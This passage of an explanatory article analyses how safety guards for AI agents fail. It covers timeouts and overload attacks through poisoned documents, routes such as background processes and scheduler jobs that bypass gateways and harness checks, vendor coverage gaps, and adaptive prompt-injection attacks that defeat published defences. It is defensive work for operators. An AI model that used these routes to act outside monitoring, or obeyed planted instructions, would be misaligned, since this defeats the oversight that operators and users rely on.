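Browser developers faced this choice long before developers of AI guards did. A website proves its identity with a certificate, and the authority that issued the certificate can revoke it, for instance after somebody steals the site's secret key. Browsers used to check whether a certificate was still valid by querying the authority's server. If the server didn't respond, most browsers accepted the certificate anyway, a policy known as "soft-fail".

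Browsers had good reasons to allow a connection when the check got no answer. The certificate authorities' servers sometimes went down, and a browser that required an answer would have made every site that used the affected authority unreachable. Hotel Wi-Fi networks also often blocked the check until the guest had logged in, and the login page itself might have a certificate that needed checking.

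But a thief with a stolen certificate normally has to control the connection between the browser and the real site, and can then also block the browser's request to the authority, so the check failed in the case it was meant for. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared it in 2012 to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. *h* was tiny across all failed checks but close to 1 among those that failed because of an attack, and the browser could not tell which failures were attacks. Google's Chrome largely stopped making these requests during the connection and instead downloaded a list of important revoked certificates in advance. The list was incomplete, but a thief could not disable it by blocking one request.

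An attacker can cause a similar failure in a guard that reasons in writing before giving its verdict. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, studied guards that read the web pages, files and messages an agent has fetched, so anyone who can place text where the agent will read it can also get it to the guard. They used an automated search to find passages that made a guard reason for far longer than usual. They developed the passages against one open guard model, then tried them on other models.

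The guards' reasoning grew to between 13 and 63 times its normal length across the eight models in the main results, one of which was used to develop the passages. Six earlier methods for overloading language models, tested on one of the eight, lengthened the reasoning by at most 20%. The models included Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both now old, so the exact multiples may not hold for the guards companies run today. The weakness probably doesn't depend on those models, because it comes from asking a guard to analyse untrusted text carefully.

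One poisoned document can also hold up agents that never read it. In one test, a supervising program gave tasks to four agents that had to take turns using a single guard. The agent with the poisoned document occupied the guard for more than 12 minutes. The system completed 23.3% less work, and the other agents waited between 113 and 146 seconds.

The most useful experiment for deciding whether to block or allow had a shopping agent attempt ten tasks on a purpose-built website under each of four conditions.

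| Condition | Tasks completed | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Attack, no time limit set | 4 of 10 | 5 |
| Attack, allow after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Attack, block after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 34 |

When the guard was set to allow actions after a 30-second timeout, the agent went through a checkout in 11 steps, and the guard timed out on 10 of them. The agent entered payment details and submitted the order without review. When the guard was set to block actions after the same timeout, it stopped 34 of 55. With only ten tasks per condition, the differences in completed tasks could easily be chance. The timings may also be unreliable, since the reported average under blocking was 57.5 seconds per step, longer than the 30-second limit. The unreviewed payment is stronger evidence, because one case is enough to show that an agent can pay without review.

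Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins under either policy, but the two outcomes are not equally bad. The attacker can stop the service if the operator blocks actions, but can get actions past the guard if the operator allows them. A fraudster who wants a payment to go through gains nothing from a blocked checkout, so blocking removes the fraudster's reason to attack. However, it makes the attack more attractive to people who want to cause disruption.

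Even if the operator limits how much a guard may write, they still need a rule for what happens when the guard reaches the limit before giving a verdict. In the researchers' test with several agents, a guard that reached its limit passed malicious content it would normally have blocked. A low enough limit does restrict how long one poisoned call can delay the others, but some of the calls in that test ran to more than 82,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, before they reached the limit.

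The researchers also tried a standard filter for planted instructions, which failed to flag their passages. They argue that a more capable guard would make things worse because it would follow the planted structure more faithfully, but their evidence for this is mixed. In one comparison, a passage slowed GPT-4o mini by a factor of 27.6 but DeepSeek-R1, a model built for long reasoning, by a factor of only 6.9.

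### Policies between blocking and allowing

The simplest alternative is to retry the check. If 1% of checks fail at random, a single retry leaves 0.01% without a verdict, assuming the failures are independent. LiteLLM's generic interface allows up to five retries, each with the full time limit, so a five-second limit can become a 30-second wait. It retries only if the connection was made and then lost or timed out, on the reasoning that a server refusing connections is unlikely to recover within the same request. Retries don't help with a permanent fault, and they make an overload attack worse because the guard rereads the poisoned text each time.

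When the retries run out, a simpler backup check can take over. For the coding agent, this could be the harness's own check on which folder a command would delete. It misses things that a model would catch, but it needs no server.

Whether a backup is worth having depends on two more numbers: the share of harmful calls it catches, *c*, and the share of harmless calls it blocks by mistake, *f*. Its average cost per call is

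*h*(1 − *c*)*H* + (1 − *h*)*fB*.

In the earlier case, where *H* = $1,000, *B* = $0.10 and one call in 10,000 is harmful, blocking everything and allowing everything each cost about ten cents per call. A backup that catches 60% of harmful calls and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones costs 4.5 cents per call. But if one call in 100 is harmful, the backup costs about $4 per call, while blocking everything still costs about ten cents. An attacker would also look for calls that the backup misses, which lowers *c*. A weak backup therefore works well for accidental outages but poorly against attacks, much like the browser's soft-fail check.

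Operators can also restrict the agent while the guard is down. The break-even harm was about $1,000 per call, but *H* varies greatly between actions. Reading a project file will rarely cost anyone $1,000, whereas deleting a folder or sending a payment could. A harness could allow file reads and hold deletions and payments until the guard recovers. The agent would keep doing part of its work, and the developer would see from the waiting calls that something was wrong. The harness needs a fixed list of tools that count as harmless, which takes some care to write because reading a file can expose a password if the agent can also send messages.

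All of this assumes that a blocked action leaves things as they were. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, point out that this is not always true, and give the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car as it approaches an obstacle at high speed. They define a safety margin that is positive while all is well and negative after a failure. For a shopping agent, it could be the user's bank balance minus their monthly living costs. The value of a situation is the best result any course of action could achieve, measured at its worst moment:

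*V* = max over courses of action (min over time of the safety margin).

If *V* is at least zero, some course of action avoids failure, but doing nothing may not. In the car, steering away might keep the margin positive while blocking the steering command makes it negative. Pandya and colleagues therefore trained a guard that replaces a risky action with a safer one. In simulations of driving, online shopping and driver assistance, it balanced safety and task performance better than guards that only flag and block.

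That guard addresses a slightly different problem, though, because it has to be running to choose the safer action. Its replacement actions come from a trained language model, so it can't produce them if an outage takes down the model. A fallback for a broken guard therefore can't depend on the component that failed.

*AuthGuard-R*, the design for a gate between a language model and a robot, meets this requirement with a short list of actions fixed in advance. When the gate cannot approve an action, ordinary work stops, but the robot may still stop moving, release a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or call a human. A separate policy sets narrow conditions for these actions, so nobody has to judge them during the emergency. A chatbot operator could do something similar for users in distress by showing a fixed message with an emergency number whenever the filter is down, which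 requires no model.

The emergency list needs its own protection, since an attacker could fake an emergency to make a robot abandon its job. A related problem appeared in an early test in the paper. The robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the policy omitted that condition, so the gate approved a return it should have blocked. With the condition added, the gate rejected the same action. All 240 of the paper's live attack trials ran against a working gate, so they provide no evidence of how well the emergency list performs when the gate is down.

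## Actions that never reach the guard

A guard can be running, return a valid verdict every time and judge every call correctly, and still protect very little, because it checks only the actions that cross its enforcement point, the place in the system where it can inspect and block an action. If 40% of an agent's forbidden actions cross that point and the guard blocks 99% of those, it stops 39.6% of all forbidden actions. Perfect accuracy would raise that share only to 40%, while routing another 10% of all forbidden actions through the guard would raise it to about 49.5%.

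### One file write by three routes

The coding agent from the earlier example, whose developer wants to free some disk space, might work under a policy that forbids changing any file outside the project. If the model decides to replace a photograph in the developer's home folder with a smaller copy, the agent could make that change in any of three ways.

1. **A tool server behind a gateway.** A tool server is a separate program that offers tools to the harness. The harness sends it a message with the tool's name, the file's path and the new content. A guard in a gateway between the two programs receives the whole message and can refuse to pass it on.
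2. **The harness's own file function.** The model's request may look the same, but the harness asks the operating system to write the file and sends nothing to a tool server. The gateway has nothing to check, and its log has no entry.
3. **A background process.** The model asks for a shell command that starts a compression script and returns at once. The script then works through the photographs for ten minutes. A guard inside the harness can judge the command that starts the script, but the writes that follow are not tool calls, so the harness never submits them to the guard. If the script reads its list of folders from a file, that list can change after the guard has approved the command.

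A developer who tests the gateway with a forbidden write to the tool server will see a denial, but this test doesn't cover the other two routes.

### Fifteen paths and eight placements

Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) tried to list all such routes in *guardscope*. They identified 15 paths from a model's decision to an effect and eight placements for a control, including no control at all. For each combination of path and placement, they worked out whether the control checks the action, the action bypasses the control, or something outside the policy prevents the action. A firewall that refuses every direct connection to the internet would count as prevention because it applies no policy to the individual action.

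The table gives their results. The kernel is the core of the operating system. Programs must go through it to open a file, start another program or send data. "Depends" means the result varies with how the operator connected the parts.

| Path | Gateway | Gateway, direct connections blocked | The same, local tool servers included | Inside the harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that works only in the harness's memory | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked | bypassed |
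| Harness's own file or network operation | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Command the harness runs and waits for | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked |
| Direct network connection | bypassed | prevented | prevented | bypassed | checked |
| Helper program on the same machine | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Tool server over HTTP | checked | checked | checked | checked | checked |
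| Local tool server over pipes | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
| Local tool server over another channel | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | depends | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Sub-agent | depends | depends | depends | depends | checked |
| Job handed to a scheduler | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | depends |
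| Background process | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Effect taken from the model's text, with no tool call | bypassed | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Request to a tool server other than a tool call | depends | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |

The harness column covers three placements that had identical results: the harness's own permission rules, those rules plus a gateway, and a policy engine that runs where the harness dispatches tool calls.

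A plain gateway checks one path out of 15, calls to tool servers over HTTP, the protocol of the web. Controls inside the harness check five, and a control in the kernel could check 13. Five paths bypass every placement above the kernel:

- the harness's own file and network operations
- helper programs on the same machine
- jobs handed to a scheduler
- background processes
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness.

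Most products are placed where coverage is narrow. Working mostly from documentation, Toyoda and colleagues classified a dozen gateways, including LiteLLM, as able to run in the plain arrangement. They found only one control that enforces a policy from the kernel.

"One path out of 15" counts kinds of action, not how often an agent uses each kind. A plain gateway would cover everything done by a customer-service agent that works only through HTTP tool servers, but almost none of the work of a coding agent that mostly edits local files and runs commands. The list of paths may also be incomplete, because the researchers built it from real harnesses and discussions with two AI models and haven't proved that there are no others.

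At least one entry in Toyoda and colleagues' table looks too pessimistic. The table lists a harness's own file operations as bypassing every check inside the harness, and their example is the Read, Write and Edit tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code evaluates its permission rules before any tool runs, including Read and Edit. *guardscope* itself notes that this path includes a tool call, which a harness could check. Whether it does depends on who wrote the harness, so "depends" would be a fairer entry. The entry for background processes is better supported, because there is no tool call to check when the script writes to the photograph.

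### What the controls checked in practice

To test the table, the researchers ran the same 15 actions under each placement and compared each control's records with a kernel-level log. Seven of the actions were tool calls, made either over HTTP or to a local tool server. The other eight were file writes, program starts, direct network connections and attempts to read credentials. A script replayed the actions, so no model chose them.

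The plain gateway recorded decisions only for the HTTP tool calls. Blocking direct connections stopped two more actions. With both the harness's permission rules and a gateway in place, the controls checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect in every run without any policy evaluation. An operator reading that setup's logs would see two working guards and a decision for every tool call.

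For the kernel placement, the researchers used ActPlane, the control that Zheng, Wu and colleagues present in *ActPlane* (2026). It allowed six actions, denied one by killing a program as it started, and missed eight: all seven tool calls and one network message, sent by a method that ActPlane's documentation lists as a gap.

This result is much weaker than the 13 paths in the table might lead an operator to expect. The table lists tool calls over HTTP and local pipes among those a kernel control checks, but ActPlane checked none of these calls. Toyoda and colleagues still say the runs confirmed their predictions, because they read the kernel column as the most that a control in that position could check. A control's actual coverage depends on its hooks, the kernel operations its developers chose to intercept, so for someone comparing products, 13 is an upper limit.

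But the two setups missed almost entirely different actions. The harness rules and gateway checked the seven tool calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions, so together they covered 14 of the 15, though that total comes from adding up separate runs. The researchers recommend this kind of pairing, but none of their eight placements includes it.

The experiment's 15 actions also tested only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, tool calls over local pipes, the harness's own operations and direct network connections. The results for the other 11, including background processes, rest on reasoning alone. "Checked" means only that the action crossed an enforcement point, so a guard that approved everything would get the same coverage score as one that never made a mistake. ActPlane denied only one action, which shows that it can block something but not how reliably. Operators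 may also have trouble installing it, since it failed to load on two other versions of the Linux kernel.

### Why a second guard may not help

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining controls above the kernel gives them more information for judging actions but does not extend their coverage. For the five paths listed above, this follows from the table. If the compression script's route bypasses both the gateway and the harness's rules, installing both leaves that route unguarded. Combining them does help in judging the actions that both receive, because the gateway provides the exact message on its way to the tool server and the harness provides the conversation that led to it.

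The conclusion doesn't always hold, though. An operator who starts with a plain gateway and adds the harness's rules goes from one checked path to five. Blocking direct connections as well closes a sixth. A second guard extends coverage whenever it checks a route that the first one doesn't, and the operator needs at least one guard on each route that the agent uses.

### Seeing more and understanding less

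A kernel control can cover nearly every action, but it receives much less information about each one, which is a reason not to put every guard there. When the agent overwrites the photograph through a tool server, the gateway receives the tool's name, the path and the new content. A guard inside the harness can also have the session, including the developer's request to free some disk space. The kernel control receives only a record that a certain program opened a certain path for writing. That record doesn't show which tool call caused the write or whether the developer asked for it. The control also receives the same kind of record for every other program on the machine, including the developer's photo editor.

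A kernel control can enforce "write nothing outside the project", but not "write outside the project only if the user asked for it". Zheng and colleagues offer some evidence of how many real rules are of each kind. They found 1,361 rules in the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents.

| What a guard needs in order to enforce the rule | Share of rules |
|---|---|
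| The agent's reasoning, communication or style | 17% |
| The contents of a file | 38% |
| A single command, file access or connection | 29% |
| The order of several events, or where data came from | 16% |

ActPlane can enforce only the last two kinds, which make up 45% of the rules. Even these can rarely be enforced as written. Only 26% of the rules outside the first row name the commands or files involved. For example, a kernel can't enforce an instruction to run the full test suite before committing until somebody specifies which command runs the tests.

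In ActPlane, an agent that has read the project translates each rule into a precise condition, which the kernel enforces. For rules about where data came from or which program started another, ActPlane labels a program and passes the label to any programs that program starts and any files it writes. The compression script would inherit the coding agent's label, so the kernel could stop it when it opened a photograph, even ten minutes after the command returned. The developer's photo editor would not have the label, so the rule would not affect it.

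Zheng and colleagues tested this on 38 rules from real projects. A model generated realistic coding sessions for each rule, including three that broke it. In one of the three, the agent made the forbidden change through an ordinary tool call. In another it wrote a script and ran it, and in the last it made the change through a command that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114 violations. Three guards that check tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. One was a language model, one matched text patterns and one tracked the flow of data between tools. They performed about as well as ActPlane on the ordinary tool calls but caught almost none of the changes made through harmless-looking commands.

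Since the guards performed comparably when they could all see the violation, most of the difference probably comes from what each could see. The percentages are less informative because ActPlane's developers built the test to examine indirect routes, and two of the three violations of each rule use one. How often agents break rules this way in ordinary work is unknown.

Refusals from the kernel are also harder for an agent to understand. When ActPlane returned only a generic error, it detected 75.4% of violations, but the agent complied in just 31.4% of those cases. When ActPlane added an explanation, such as a reminder to run the tests first, the agent complied in 97.7%. An agent that receives only "operation not permitted" may take it for a technical fault and try another way to do the same thing.

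Some unsafe actions get past even a control in the kernel, such as ActPlane. On 361 office and personal-assistant tasks designed to involve an unsafe step, an agent without ActPlane did something unsafe in 106. With ActPlane, 28 of those unsafe actions still went through. Some involved harmful words, which ActPlane is not designed to assess. In others, the agent uploaded a file to a separate service or changed a record in that service's database. ActPlane had a suitable rule for these actions, but the change happened inside the other service, where ActPlane had no hook.

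### Gaps that vendors document

Several vendors describe gaps of this kind openly, though operators have to read well into the documentation to find them. Prempti, an experimental guard for coding agents from the team behind the widely used security monitor Falco, checks each tool call before it runs. *Introducing Prempti* (2026), published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, explains that the guard works from the call as the agent declares it. If an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti receives the two commands, `gcc main.c -o main` and `./main`, but not what the program then does. By guardscope's definition, it has checked both commands. CNCF recommends Falco's kernel monitoring to cover what the program does when it runs.

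Claude Code's sandbox has the opposite gap. The sandbox is an optional boundary that the operating system enforces around shell commands and any programs they start, so it would contain the compression script. But Claude Code's file tools and local tool servers run outside it. Anthropic notes that the Read tool can still open a folder listed under the sandbox's `denyRead` setting, because the tool follows the permission rules instead. A developer may therefore have to block a folder of passwords in both the sandbox settings and the permission rules. Anthropic's more thorough remedy is to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine, which puts everything behind a single boundary.

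#### The AISIX gateway

AISIX, one of the gateways that guardscope classifies, screens the text that passes between applications and models. API7, the company that makes AISIX, says in its *Guardrail Behavior* documentation that no guard runs when an application uploads or downloads a file through the gateway's Files routes. A passage that a guard would block in a chat message therefore gets through in an uploaded file, even if the guard is set to fail closed, because the gateway never calls the guard. The usage log's fields for guard findings stay empty for these requests, and nothing indicates that no check took place.

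The gateway does screen requests to start a batch job, in which a model works through many prompts at once. That helps only if the prompts are in the request itself. If the application uploaded them earlier in a file, the guard checks only the request that refers to them, not the prompts.

Whether a guard runs in AISIX can also depend on the name an application uses for a model. An operator can put several models in a group and let the gateway pick one for each request. A guard attached to one of those models runs when the application requests that model by name, but not when it requests the group, even if the gateway then picks the same model.

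An update can also reduce what a guard checks. AISIX used to screen some of the reasoning that models write before an answer, as a side effect of how it handled three kinds of traffic, but it no longer does. API7 warns that a rule that used to block a response because of a term in the reasoning may now let that response through, even though the rule hasn't changed.

#### OpenAI's Agents SDK

OpenAI's Agents SDK is a library for building systems in which agents hand work to one another. Developers attach guards to individual agents, but the library's guide, *Guardrails*, says that an input guard runs only if its agent is first in the workflow, and an output guard only if its agent is last. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* confirms both restrictions.

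Suppose a company builds a refunds agent with an input guard that rejects suspicious claims. When a developer tests the agent by itself, it is the first agent, so the guard runs and blocks the test claims. In production, customers talk to a reception agent, which hands refund requests to the refunds agent. Because the refunds agent is now second, its guard never runs, even though the guard's code hasn't changed.

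For workflows like this, OpenAI advises developers to put checks next to the tool that has the effect, and the library offers tool guards for doing so. These guards cover tools that the developer has written as functions, but not the tools that OpenAI hosts or the built-in ones for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying changes to files. A newer version of the guide adds that they don't cover handoffs between agents either. A coding agent might therefore have a guard on a function that looks up the weather and none on its shell. The developer can still require a person to approve each shell command, since the library's approval step is separate from its guards.

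Input guards can also act too late, because by default they run in parallel with the agent to save time. According to OpenAI, the model may already have run tools when the guard flags the input. The guard then halts the run and reports a block, but this doesn't undo an email the agent has already sent. Setting `runInParallel` to `false` makes the agent wait for the guard's result.

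## When the guard runs but its verdict is wrong

Suppose the coding agent's guard returns a clear "allow" or "deny" for every tool call, and the harness obeys it. The safety of the photographs then depends on the guard's judgement, which developers usually know only from its test scores. Even an accurate score can be a poor guide to how well the guard will judge the calls it receives in use.

### Judging something other than the action

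Sometimes a guard judges only part of an action. Fiddler's guard does this in open mode when a message exceeds its length limit. A guard model that reads only the start of a long command would also miss whatever the rest does.

The guard and the program can also interpret the same text differently. Suppose the project folder contains a link to the developer's photo folder. The guard allows a deletion because the file's path begins with the project's name, but the operating system follows the link and deletes a photograph outside the project. A more accurate guard model would do no better, because the path alone doesn't show where the link leads.

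Anthropic has closed some gaps of this kind in Auto Mode, a guard for Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that uploading code can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the destination is private or public. The guard now looks up the destination before it judges the upload. When a command could discard unsaved work, the guard also receives a list of what has changed.

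In other cases the text is complete but looks harmless by itself. Thomas Vissers of Blue41 describes an email assistant that sorted messages by its owner's rules. An outsider could get a message sorted wrongly by including a line that read like an ordinary label. Vissers argues in *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails* that a text classifier would pass that line, because the harm came from how this assistant used labels. Blue41 sells monitoring for AI agents as an alternative to such classifiers, but the example holds regardless.

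Testing and use also commonly differ in language. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes an October 2024 exercise, organised with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which about 40 researchers probed several AI systems. Meta's Llama model shared information about joining terrorist groups when they asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The researchers were testing the model's own safeguards, but a separate classifier tested mostly in English could fail in the same way.

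An average score can hide a guard's weakness in some languages. If a guard misses 2% of harmful requests in English and 50% in other languages, and 90% of harmful requests are in English, it misses 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8% overall. But an attacker can choose to write in another language, where the guard misses 50%.

### One guard, five miss rates

Overall accuracy is a bad measure of a guard because nearly all traffic is harmless. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, a guard that approves everything is 99.9% accurate. The miss rate, which is the share of dangerous items the guard allows, avoids this problem. But it depends heavily on which dangerous items the testers chose, as Auto Mode shows.

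Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) introduced auto mode in March for users who had stopped reading the permission prompts they approved. A language-model classifier judges tool calls in the user's place. Anthropic and outside researchers have since published at least five figures for how often dangerous actions get through.

| What the testers used | Share that got through |
|---|---|
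| Production traffic | 17% |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |
| Dangerous commands inserted into a study of paid testers | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 7% |
| 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten runs each | 0% |

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test of an early version, quotes the first figure from Anthropic and reports the 81% from its own test. The test's tasks made clear what the user wanted but not how far the agent could go, and these are the hardest cases for a guard to judge. The 81% also includes risky changes that the agent made by editing files, and many of those edits bypassed the classifier, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review*. Part of the figure therefore reflects gaps in the classifier's coverage, not wrong verdicts.

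Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the guard for two weeks at Anthropic's request. Anthropic then strengthened the guard, and its miss rate against Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo built its attacks to find the guard's weak points.

These figures come from different versions of the guard and different test sets, so none of them is the single miss rate of Auto Mode. The 0% measures how often an attack succeeded against the model and the guard together, rather than how often the guard alone missed one.

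### What zero in 720 can support

The 0% figure, which attracted the most attention, comes from a test of prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that an agent will read. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code against 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in Auto Mode, including Opus 5.

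A result of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Let *p* be the chance that an attack succeeds. If *n* runs are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

Ten runs of one scenario provide much less evidence than one run each of ten scenarios, because a planted instruction that fails to fool a model once will probably fail again. The bound is 3/72, or about 4.2%, if only the scenarios are independent, compared with 3/720, or about 0.4%, for 720 independent runs. If 4% of attacks of this kind worked every time, a random draw of 72 scenarios would still contain none of them about 5% of the time (0.96⁷²).

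If an agent faced 1,000 such attacks, up to about four could succeed under the first bound and 42 under the second. Running each scenario 100 times instead of ten would do little to reduce the uncertainty. Trajectory Labs would have needed about 3,000 separate scenarios to bring the second, more cautious bound down to 0.1%.

Both calculations also assume that future attacks resemble a random draw from the same pool. Attackers don't choose at random, so neither bound covers kinds of attack missing from the pool. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not tested. Anthropic says the attacks were therefore unseen for every model in the test. That is a fair way to compare models, but it also means nobody had tuned the attacks against Opus 5 or Auto Mode.

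The test is also weak evidence about the guard itself. With Auto Mode off and no other safeguard, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, about two attacks succeeded in 2,160 runs, so the guard had almost nothing to stop. Even if the guard had no effect, there would be a one in four chance that both successes fell in the unguarded half of the test.

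The same test gives better evidence for the guard that did worse. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran in the company's coding agent, Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on. The reviewer let through 42 attacks but almost certainly stopped many others.

### An attack from outside the set

On 26 August 2026, less than two weeks after Auto Mode became the default on several of Anthropic's plans, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes as wunderwuzzi, published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. He reported that a request to summarise a web page could end with an attacker's code running on the user's machine. The attack succeeded in 60–80% of his attempts, on what he called a small sample size. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, it succeeded in three of five runs in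 two configurations and four of five in a third.

Three successes in five runs give only a rough estimate, consistent with any true rate between about 15% and 95%. But luck is a very unlikely explanation for the gap with Anthropic's figure. If attacks of this kind succeeded 4.2% of the time, only about one in 1,400 sets of five runs would have three or more successes.

Crosley points out that both results can be correct because Rehberger's attack was not among the 72 scenarios. Crosley adds that each step of the attack is reasonable by itself. A guard that judges one call at a time could therefore give a defensible verdict at each step and still allow the attack.

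The guard also blocked actions it should have allowed. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog the next day (2026) that in a few cases Auto Mode stopped the agent from shutting down the harmful code. A wrong denial usually wastes a little time, but these allowed an attack to continue.

Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which told him the product was working as designed. By his paraphrase, quoted in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the company added that Auto Mode rests on "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Anthropic's announcement had also said that the feature "does not eliminate risk" and advised users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves. But a reader who saw only the chart showing 0.00% would have got a different impression.

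In July, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios with its safeguards on. The Decoder covered the result under a bolder headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. If the scenarios are independent, zero successes in 129 leaves a 95% upper bound of 2.3% on the attack success rate.

A per-attempt rate also understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from a separate benchmark, where attackers beat Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and in 2.0% within 15 attempts. That was the best result of any model in the comparison. Attackers beat GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases.

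### Attacks adapted to the defence

Rehberger's result follows a pattern that researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions had documented ten months earlier. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round a model's rules. The developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but had usually tested them on a fixed list of known attacks or with automated methods that ignored how the defence worked.

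The researchers instead used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker makes an attempt, observes the result, revises the attempt and repeats. They automated this in several ways and also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% |
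| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| A separate classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | above 90%, but 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden test | Data Sentinel, MELON | every case for Data Sentinel, 76–95% for MELON |

MetaSecAlign allows the most direct comparison, because the defence and the tasks stayed the same and only the attacks changed. The reported success rate for attackers on a public benchmark was 2%, but adapted attacks on the same benchmark succeeded 96% of the time.

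Only the six defences in the last two rows are guards, and they did little better than the rest. Many successful injections looked like routine office instructions, so if the four classifiers had been strict enough to catch them, they would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text.

These are worst-case figures, and they don't predict how often a guard will fail in ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power. When they attacked the classifiers, the attacking program also received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider would often not have. The researchers also caution against ranking the defences by these numbers, because the tests differed. But human participants had limited information and still, between them, succeeded in every scenario in a selected subset, where the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

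Nasr and colleagues point out that a test score can also mislead because researchers often use a model to decide whether an attack succeeded, and that model can be wrong for the same reasons as the guard. The team checked its own successful attacks by hand.

#### Results since October 2025

Later work has mostly confirmed the gap between fixed and adapted attacks, though its size varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. All three again did well against fixed attacks, but adapted attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. This is lower than the 2025 figures, even though the researchers ran the adapted attacks on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable. The two studies used different models and attacks, so the lower figure isn't evidence that the defences have improved.

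A guard's score also depends on the attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) found that models resisted less as the attacking model became stronger. In one comparison, a ready-made attack broke two of 80 scenarios, while the researchers' adaptive attack broke six with a budget of 25 queries. Six in 80 is far below the rates of 2025, but the paper still concludes that prompt injection "is not solved". A guard's score could therefore go out of date simply because attackers have better models.

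Some checks have held up. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations in which a model had to keep secrets. The attacking program revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

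That zero is stronger evidence than the zero in 720 because the attacks adapted to the defence, but the task was also easier. A program can search an answer for a secret that its developer already knows, but there is no list of every command that might destroy something valuable. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposed a test of code-based checks on an agent's actions, in which the attacker knows the policy. In June 2026 it was still unknown whether such checks would withstand a strong attack of that kind.

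### What Vassilev's proof establishes

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, argues in a proof published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt exists that makes the AI disregard them. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* explains that the proof builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements it can neither prove nor disprove, and that adding axioms to settle them leaves others open. Similarly, Vassilev argues, developers can add a rule for each prompt that gets through, but other prompts will still work.

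The proof shows that at least one such prompt exists, but it gives no method for finding one and no estimate of how many there are. The theorem holds for a guard that fails on half of all harmful requests and also for one that fails on a single request nobody will ever type, so an operator can't use it to predict how often a guard will fail in practice.

The theorem does rule out one kind of claim. No vendor can truthfully say that a guard blocks every possible harmful prompt, however good its test results, unless the guard also stops the system from doing anything useful. (A guard that denies everything lets nothing through.)

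Vassilev recommends that developers search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails against each one, and plan to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. His goal is to reach the point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". Whether developers can reach it depends on how hard the remaining prompts are to find, which they can learn only by testing.

### Four covert tests of chatbots

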